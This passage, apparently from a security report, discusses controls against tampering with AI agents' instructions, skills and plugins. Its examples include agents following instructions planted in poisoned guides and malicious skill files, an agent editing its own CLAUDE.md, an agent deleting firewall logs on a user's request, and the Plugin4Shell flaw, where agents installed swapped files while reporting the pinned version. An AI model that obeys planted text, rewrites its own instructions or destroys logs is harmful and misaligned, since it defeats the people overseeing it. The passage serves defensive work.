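Phishing-resistant sign-in uses a hardware security key or a passkey that works only with the real website's address, so a fake login page gets nothing an attacker can reuse. It has the best evidence of any control here. Google's *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (2019) describes a year-long study with two American universities. Codes sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while nobody who used only security keys fell victim to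 targeted phishing. Google sells security keys, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The study covered ordinary accounts, but wiki editors' accounts can be phished the same way, so the benefit should largely carry over.

Stronger sign-in doesn't stop insiders and does little against stolen tokens, such as the one in the Amazon Q case. The credential behind Miasma was in infostealer logs for seven weeks, and a token that expired after a day would have been useless for almost all of that time. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC's August advice also calls for short-lived credentials where possible and a distinct identity for each agent. The main drawback of short-lived credentials is that a service stops working if it can't renew its token.

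Account recovery needs the same care. In the running example, five help-desk employees can reset any password. If one of them will register a new security key for anyone who phones with a convincing story, an intruder can get into an editor's account without the old key. The company could require its nine editors to collect new keys in person, which would be a minor inconvenience.

### Approval that the deployment system enforces

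On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file lists who is responsible for reviewing changes to particular files. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection*, a blog post about Codex by a practitioner, Vaughan, recommends listing AGENTS.md there so that security staff review every change. These entries are advisory unless the repository's branch protection rules require a review, as devopsabcs-engineering points out. The rules should also cover CODEOWNERS itself, since hackerbot-claw tried to get itself added to a list of owners.

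When the system blocks edits until a second person approves them, an intruder needs a second account, and an insider needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The published cases suggest that this control is better at stopping unreviewed edits than at catching harmful ones during review. Datadog's rules kept an attacker's commit out of its main branch, but xAI's reviewers missed the February change to Grok's prompt.

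The company should enforce approval when the text reaches the agent. If staff approve a prompt in a repository but the agent loads it from a database, anyone who can write to the database can bypass the review. The deployment system should therefore fetch the approved text itself and refuse any version without a record of a second person's approval. The six agencies recommend cryptographic signing for authorised instructions, which would let the system check approval automatically.

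Two of Vaughan's suggested checks are closer to reminders than enforced controls. One blocks commits that change AGENTS.md, but the developer can switch it off with a single setting. The other compares AGENTS.md with a stored hash before Codex runs a command. If there is no stored hash, it only prints a warning. The project in NVIDIA's demonstration had no AGENTS.md until the tampered library created one, so there would probably have been no stored hash, and Codex could have run the command despite the warning.

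Approving runbook changes takes more time than approving system prompt changes because runbooks change more often. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each change, 2,000 runbook changes a year would take 333 hours, or about nine working weeks, while 50 system prompt changes would take about eight hours. The company could reduce the time spent on runbooks by reviewing changes in weekly batches, as long as the agent used the old version until the new one was approved.

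### Settings that a project file cannot override

A company can also set rules centrally for every copy of a coding agent. According to Vaughan, it can distribute a Codex configuration that overrides user and project settings. This configuration can make AGENTS.md read-only for the agent and require a particular check in every session. Anthropic's documentation describes similar managed settings for Claude Code.

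Managed settings limit what someone with write access to a repository can achieve. A project file could not give the agent permissions that the company had forbidden. Some products also let the company block hooks from project files, which would stop hooks like those Miasma planted. The model would still read a tampered AGENTS.md and might follow it, but only within those limits.

Vaughan also suggests adding rules to AGENTS.md that no other instruction file may override. The agent receives these rules as ordinary text, so they may make it less likely to follow a planted instruction but can't guarantee that it won't. He acknowledges that a well-written injection could get past them.

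An intruder who controls the account that distributes central settings could loosen the rules on every developer's computer at once, so changes to those settings need at least as much protection as changes to the system prompt.

### Logs, alerts and rollback

A change log should record who made each edit, who approved it and the full text before and after. The company also needs to keep the text the agent loaded in each session, because an attacker may restore the original within a minute, as in the wfx-loot campaign. The six agencies advise running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Otherwise, an attacker who changed the instructions could make the agent delete the evidence.

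Alerts can help distinguish a stolen account from a dishonest insider. Each change to the system prompt could trigger a message to the account's owner, sent through a channel that account doesn't control, asking whether they made the change. Someone whose account was stolen would say no, but a dishonest employee would say yes, so the other editors should get the message too.

The value of an alert depends on how quickly someone acts on it. Grok's May edit lasted up to 42 hours. In that time, an agent that starts 20 sessions an hour would start 840 under a tampered prompt, compared with five if someone reversed the edit within 15 minutes.

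The UK code recommends being able to restore a "known good state", and the six agencies recommend versioning and rollback. Restoring the prompt may not help sessions already under way, and the agent may have saved some of the tampered text to memory or created accounts on servers. So the company would also have to end those sessions, check the agent's memory and undo its actions. The NCSC's August advice includes being able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting off its network access.

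### When the approver is compromised too

A single phishing campaign or compromised administrator can give an attacker both approvers' accounts. Adding a third approver wouldn't help much if the same administrator could reset all three passwords.

Protecting authors' and approvers' accounts separately would make it harder for one attack to compromise both. Different administrators could manage the two sets of accounts, and each approval could require the approver to touch a security key while viewing the change. If an attacker still compromised both an author and an approver, a one-hour delay between approval and release, with an alert to every owner, would give another owner a chance to object. Urgent fixes would then have to wait or go through an emergency procedure.

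A second AI model is a poor replacement for the human approver, because a planted instruction can influence the model that reviews it too. The models that Qu and colleagues tested also missed many of the same attacks. The six agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, which is sensible as an extra layer.

### When an agent can edit its own instructions

Codex and Claude Code can write text that later sessions load, so a tampered page could lead an agent to change its own future instructions. In some runs of the Context Hub audit, a poisoned guide led Opus to edit CLAUDE.md in this way.

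The six agencies advise against letting agents change their own privileges, but that advice doesn't clearly cover an agent's instructions. According to Vaughan, Codex prevents itself from writing to its configuration folders, but users have to add the same protection for AGENTS.md. That protection doesn't stop a software dependency from writing the file before Codex starts. Vaughan also reports that, as of version 0.128.0, Codex did not check where an AGENTS.md file came from, though this may have changed since.

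The company can still let an agent submit suggested changes under its own identity for a person to approve. However, an employee could tell the agent to write an edit and then approve that edit, which would formally meet the two-person rule while leaving one person in control. The deployment system should therefore treat an agent's edit as the work of whoever started the session and require approval from someone else.

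Saved memory is harder to review because it changes often and has to be automatic to be useful. For an agent that can restart services, the simplest choice is to turn saved memory off and put anything worth remembering in the runbook.

### When a senior manager orders staff to skip review

An executive may have the authority to tell the people who run the deployment system to release a prompt without review. xAI promised in May 2025 that no individual employee could make an unauthorised change, but such a rule does not restrict someone who can authorise changes. Whether the executive is misusing their access depends on the limits set by the board or the owners.

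Some emergencies justify skipping review. The deployment system could let an executive do this but, for example, end the exception after 24 hours and automatically notify someone the executive doesn't manage, such as a board member or an outside auditor. A copy of the log should also be kept outside the company's control, because an executive who can order staff to skip a review can also order them to edit the log.

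These measures make a change to the instructions harder to hide, but they do not prevent the change. Employees can also refuse an improper order on the grounds that the auditor will see it. If the executive controls the board and chooses the auditor, the remaining check is people outside the company, provided they can see the prompt.

### Publishing system prompts

Publishing a system prompt lets people who don't answer to the company look for changes. The February edit to Grok's prompt suggests that they will, since users found it by getting Grok to show its instructions before xAI had published them. The UK code allows developers to share their log of prompt changes with the organisations and people who use the system. A dated history is more useful than the current text alone because it still shows edits the company has since reversed.

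Readers can't tell from a published prompt whether the system is running it. An auditor with access to the deployment records could check. Users could ask the model for its instructions, but the model's output may be incomplete or wrong. A published prompt also leaves out runbooks, skills and anything else the agent loads later.

Publishing a prompt also creates a security risk because, as devopsabcs-engineering warns, an agent's configuration can reveal which tools it has and where its security boundaries are. Grok has many interested readers who might notice a change, but few outsiders would read the prompt of an internal operations agent. The company in the running example would get most of the benefit of publishing by showing the prompt and its history to its own staff.

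### Limiting what a misled agent can do

An edit can get past all of these controls, so the company should also limit the damage an edit could do. In the NCSC post, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and to restrict those tools with safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement.

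Restrictions of this kind work even if the attacker controls every word of the instructions. Let *A* be the set of actions that the agent's tools and credentials allow, and *L*(*a*) the damage from action *a*. The worst that a single action can do is

max *L*(*a*) over all *a* in *A*.

Planted text can change which of its allowed actions an agent chooses, but it can't add new ones. Removing allowed actions can therefore lower the most harm the agent can do, and can never raise it. This argument fails if an allowed action lets the agent gain further powers that weren't counted, such as by granting itself access or writing a file that another program will run. The set of allowed actions therefore has to include whatever those actions make possible.

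In an example from the six agencies, an agent that installs security patches can write almost anywhere on the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. If the agent could write only to the folders that patches affect, the deletion would fail however the employee worded the request.

The operations agent in the running example needs to restart services and set up servers, but it doesn't need to delete logs or create administrator accounts on existing machines. It could receive a credential for one new server and lose it when setup is finished. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC similarly advises giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time. The software should check permission at each action, because the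 agencies warn that an attacker can exploit a system that checks only at startup.

Network limits can block some harmful steps that the agent's other permissions allow. For example, if the network allowed only approved addresses, an agent following a tampered runbook could not download a monitoring program from an unfamiliar address. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC advises denying network access by default where possible. For especially risky work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment with tools downloaded in advance.

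In Qu and colleagues' experiment, GLM-4.7 ran harmful code far less often on Claude Code than on OpenHands, which is some evidence that permission checks reduce harm. The two frameworks differ in other ways, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

David C also repeats a suggestion from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This resembles Biba's low-water mark policy and has the same drawback for an agent that works from a vendor's setup page. A company could instead require a person to approve high-impact steps. The six agencies advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which steps those are. Approvers are more likely to agree without looking if the agent asks often.

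Tight permissions also make attacks easier to notice. David C points out that attackers will probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. If the operations agent doesn't normally create administrator accounts, even one refused attempt to create one would be worth investigating.

### The controls in the running example

The table shows how the main controls apply to the system prompt and the runbook. The outside-party column covers text that the agent reads through a link, such as the cloud provider's instructions linked from the runbook.

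| Control | Insider | Stolen account | Outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 runbook editors instead of 240, with expiring access | Fewer people can make the edit | Fewer accounts are worth stealing | No effect |
| Security keys for all 9 editors and the help desk | No effect | Blocks fake login pages but not token theft | No effect |
| Short-lived tokens for automated services | Little effect | Limits how long a stolen token works | No effect |
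| Second person's approval, enforced at deployment | Requires an accomplice or a careless approver | Requires a second account | Helps only if the approver questions the link |
| Managed settings | Stop an edited file from loosening the agent's permissions | Same | Same |
| Logs, alerts and rollback | Identify the editor and shorten the attack | Let the account's owner deny the edit | Help if the log keeps the fetched text |
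| Limits on the agent's permissions | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |

The system prompt is easier to protect than the runbook. It has three editors and changes rarely, so the company could introduce security keys and enforced approval with little disruption. For the runbook, the company should first move the pages that the agent follows to a restricted space, because security keys and careful approval are much easier to manage for six editors than for 240. The company could limit the agent's permissions before the inventory is complete, and this would help even with sources that it hasn't yet found.

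## Controlling third-party text after it has been approved

The company in the running example can require a second person to approve changes to its own runbook. It can't do that for the skill or the vendor's setup page, because people outside the company edit them and can publish changes at any time. But it can keep its agent on a reviewed version of each until someone has reviewed the next one.

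### One update, from the vendor's edit to the agent

The simplest way to control third-party text after approval is to save a local copy of the approved setup page and have the agent read that copy. If the vendor later edits the page to recommend a newer installer, the agent will still read the approved version.

1. That night, a program fetches the live page, extracts its text and computes a hash. The hash doesn't match the approved copy, so the program opens a change request that shows the old and new text side by side. The agent keeps using the old copy.
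2. On Tuesday, an engineer reads the differences. She looks up who owns any new address, opens the pages that the text links to and tries the new steps on an isolated test server.
3. A second employee approves the change, and the system stores the new text with its hash and both names.
4. On Wednesday, someone asks the agent to set up a server. Before the text reaches the model, the loading program hashes it again and stops if the result differs from the approved hash.
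5. The program logs the hash, so investigators can later find out exactly what the agent read.

The agent reads the same text the engineer approved, so changing the live page on Tuesday night doesn't affect Wednesday's session. Showing people and agents different text doesn't help an attacker either. The program should hash only the extracted text, because many pages contain dates or advertisements that would otherwise trigger a review every night.

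The second step is still the weakest, because reviewers often miss harmful instructions. Four changed lines are easier to judge than a whole page, but an attacker could spread an instruction over several innocent-looking edits. Someone should therefore reread the full page from time to time.

### What a pin leaves out

A program pinned to one release can still change through the packages it depends on. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an example from the lab of Corelight, a network-security vendor. An administrator's computer ran the same release of an MCP server for five weeks. In that time, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one that handled cryptography.

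The project had its own list of hashes for those packages, but the program that launched the server did not use it. Each time the program rebuilt the server's environment, it downloaded whatever versions were current. Corelight then checked 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab, and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would also fetch dependencies from a public registry.

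These packages are code, but they can write instruction files, as NVIDIA's demonstration showed. A company that pins a skill should therefore also pin whatever the skill installs.

A plugin is a package that can contain skills, tool servers and hooks. Marketplaces list some plugins without pinning them to a fixed version. Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plugins have "no version pinning, no content hash", so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's main branch.

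### Plugin4Shell

Even a complete pin is useless if the agent doesn't check it. On 17 September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR, the firm behind the landing-page skill, sells a marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected.

A marketplace pins a plugin by listing a commit hash, which identifies a single snapshot of a repository. All four agents used the version-control program Git to request that snapshot, then installed what they received without checking that it was the right snapshot. Whoever controlled the repository could make the same request return different files, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

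This is a form of the problem that Bishop and Dilger found with path names. The agents used the hash as a lookup name, but a hash protects a file only if a program compares it with the file's contents. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the fix is a single check after the download, which stops the installation if the files don't match the pinned hash.

The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. For three of the agents, the repository also had to be on a host that allows a certain kind of misleading name. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), GitHub blocks such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted servers allow them.

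*Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) describes an attack that required no action from users, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. A clean plugin passes review and later gets a harmless update, which the marketplace pins. The attacker then swaps the files, and the next automatic update installs them.

AIR says it had working demonstrations against all four agents. Sakis, citing The Register, reports no known attack as of 21 September. AIR also calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem. That claim is hard to reconcile with ContextCrush, which was fixed seven months earlier.

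AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. The table gives their responses as of 27 September, when Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages.

| Agent | Vendor's response | What users can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Update |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August | Update |
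| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix | Use only plugins hosted on GitHub |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and plans no fix | Move to its successor, Antigravity |

OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, but Anthropic's release notes don't. For three months, an administrator who installed only updates described as security fixes would have had no reason to install that one.

IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's reply that its platform blocks the misleading names. That protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation described a pinned installation as immune to later changes in a repository's branches. A company that relied on this would have recorded pinning as a working control when it wasn't one.

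The company therefore has to test the control as the agent implements it. It could put a harmless plugin in a repository it owns, approve one version, have the repository deliver another, and see whether the agent refuses it. It should repeat the test when it updates the agent. A separate program could hash the installed files, so that the company doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. One developer's page, samy-blog.pages.dev, describes a tool called Seal that keeps a list of approved hashes in the project and checks a plugin against them before an agent loads it. But each agent has to implement Seal, so the company would need to test those checks too.

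### What a signature proves

To sign a text, a publisher uses a private key to produce a code that depends on both the key and the text. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words. A valid signature doesn't show that the words are safe, that the publisher is honest or that nobody has stolen the key.

A signature check is also looser than a pin, because it accepts every version the publisher signs instead of just one. If the publisher of the company's skill turned malicious, the next update would pass the signature check but fail the hash check. Old signatures also remain valid, so an attacker could supply an outdated version with a known flaw unless the software checks the version number or an expiry date too.

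The Miasma packages were unsafe even though they had valid signed build records. Pixee (2026), a security vendor's newsletter that cites Aikido, reports that another worm, Shai-Hulud, affected 169 npm packages that also had such records.

Badlani (2026) argues in *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* that open-source developers took 15 years to build controls such as signing and mandatory two-factor sign-in for publishers, and that agent add-ons started over by letting anyone publish. Applying those controls to skills would make it harder to impersonate publishers or hijack their accounts. It would do much less to stop attackers who publish under their own accounts, who seem to be responsible for most malicious skills.

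Signatures are more useful when the company signs the copies it has approved. The signature then shows that the company's own reviewers accepted the text, and the program that loads the text can check this even if someone has tampered with the database that stores it.

### An internal registry and limits on fetching

A company with several agents can keep its approved skills in an internal registry and use managed settings to block installation from anywhere else. One review then covers every team. If a skill turns out to be malicious, the company can withdraw it everywhere at once, whereas users of the clones on skills.sh had to delete them by hand.

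The registry should store the files themselves, because if it only links to each publisher's repository, a takeover of that repository could still affect the company whenever a pin fails. AIR says such takeovers are common and counts 925 affected skills, used by 134,000 agents. It is unclear how many takeovers involved real attackers, because Help Net Security says AIR discovered the hijackings, while Sakis says AIR gained the access itself.

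One registry may soon be able to serve several products. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, published a shared format for agent plugins in August. Anyone who can publish to a shared registry can instruct every agent that uses it, so publishing to it needs the same enforced approval as changing the system prompt.

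An approved skill can still tell the agent to open an outside page. The company can limit this with a list of allowed addresses, enforced by the network or the fetch tool. A list that allowed only Google's own documentation would have stopped AIR's landing-page skill, because the altered page was on AIR's domain. A list of allowed addresses would not have stopped ContextCrush, where strangers' rules came from a service the developer had chosen.

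The same problem arises with any site that hosts many people's work. For example, allowing all of GitHub lets the agent read text from anyone with an account, so the list should name particular repositories. The fetch tool also has to check redirects against the list, because an allowed address could send the agent to one that isn't on it.

These limits make an agent less useful when it needs to search the web about an unfamiliar error. A second agent with no access to servers could search instead and report to an engineer. Passing its findings directly to the operations agent would let untrusted text reach a trusted program through an intermediary, which Biba's rules forbid.

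A company can't rely on a local copy of a tool that runs on its publisher's servers. In the report covered by Infosecurity Magazine, OX Security suggests that buyers ask whether they would know when such a tool's code changes. The company could at least save the descriptions and instructions that the server sends and require a review when they change, but it would still have to trust the tool's code and results.

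### Frozen copies and live pages

Freezing works well against short attacks. Help Net Security notes that a hijacked release may be available for only minutes or hours. Corelight froze five MCP servers, including all their dependencies, and started them 457 times over two weeks. The installed packages matched the original list every time.

Corelight's assistants started one server 162 times in a week, or about once an hour. If every start had fetched the latest packages, a hijacked release available for three hours would have reached the computer about three times. The launcher actually reused saved packages and rebuilt them about every two days, so it would have had about a 6% chance of fetching that release. A frozen server would be affected only if someone updated it during those three hours.

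Frozen software keeps its flaws, which is the case for updating it. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already out of date, including some that affected security. Attackers can now exploit such delays quickly. The security analyst Himanshu Anand describes, in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, using a language model to turn published fixes for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in half an hour.

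Researchers are also giving vendors less time to fix flaws before publishing them. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Google's Project Zero will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic is moving to 30 days for serious flaws. Both expect others, including attackers, to find the same flaws sooner than before.

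A company can't count on a warning when a frozen version becomes dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the company behind the coding agent OpenCode fixed a serious flaw in September without issuing an advisory. Pillar Security, which found the flaw, pointed out that ordinary vulnerability scanners would therefore miss affected computers.

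Documents go out of date less visibly than software. Suppose attackers begin to exploit an optional feature, and the vendor updates its setup page to tell customers to turn it off. An agent with an old copy of the page would keep enabling the feature on every new server.

How much this matters depends mostly on how often the company reviews changes. If a vendor makes four safety-related corrections a year and the company reviews changes weekly, each correction waits 3.5 days on average, for a total of two weeks a year. With a yearly review, each would wait about six months. James Lagermann of Corelight says he has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if necessary. A company that worked at that speed would get most of the benefit of a live page and still review every change.

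It may also be worth waiting a few days before adopting an update, so that other people have time to discover an attack. The destructive prompt in Amazon Q Developer was in a released version for six days before researchers warned about it. The company could let urgent security fixes skip the wait, but it should still review them, because an attacker can call any update urgent.

### What a contract can require

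A contract could require the vendor to give notice before changing the setup page, keep a list of the people who can edit it, and report any compromise of their accounts within, say, 24 hours. It could also require the vendor to date each version of the page and publish its hash.

An intruder in the vendor's systems would ignore these terms, but requiring notice would still help, because a page that changes without notice gives the engineer a reason to phone the vendor before approving the change. A list of editors is less useful, since the company can't check it and the vendor's administrators may also have access. Incident reports help the company decide which recent changes to review again and which servers to inspect.

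General security standards cover part of this. NIST's catalogue of security controls has one for notification agreements, in which suppliers agree to tell an organisation about supply-chain compromises. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has controls on security terms in supplier agreements and on changes to suppliers' services. A company could reasonably apply these controls to a page its agent follows, but they are written for systems and services in general, and none specifies who may edit a supplier's documentation.

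The company's bargaining power also varies. A vendor may agree to notify a paying customer of changes, but someone who publishes a free skill has no contract with the company and no obligation to notify it.

### The skill and the vendor's page

In the running example, the company would copy the skill into its internal registry, pin the files and everything they install, and turn off automatic updates. It would keep a local copy of the vendor's setup page and pin the installer that the page recommends. It would do the same for the cloud provider's instructions, which the runbook links to. The operations agent's fetch tool would then need access only to these copies.

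| Event | With live sources | With reviewed copies |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's publisher releases a malicious update | The agent loads it after the next update | The update waits for review |
| An intruder alters the vendor's page for an hour | The agent reads it if it visits during that hour | The agent reads the approved copy |
| The skill was malicious when the company chose it | The agent loads it | The first review has to catch it |
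| The vendor corrects an unsafe step | The agent gets the correction on its next visit | The agent repeats the unsafe step until someone approves the correction |

The remaining risk comes mainly from harmful text that a reviewer approves. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone plants a harmful step in the vendor's page, and a 50% chance that the agent follows the step if it sees it. If the agent read the live page and always saw the altered version, the yearly risk would be 1%. If it read a reviewed copy instead, the risk would fall to 0.25%, assuming that half of such edits disappear before the company's program fetches the page and that reviewers catch half of the rest.

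The 50% may be too low for a skill written by a capable attacker. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which attacks using 2,826 malicious skill files succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and 72–74% on another agent, Qwen Code. At 96%, the risk with a reviewed copy would be about 0.5% a year. The company could reduce it further only through better reviews or tighter limits on what the agent can do.
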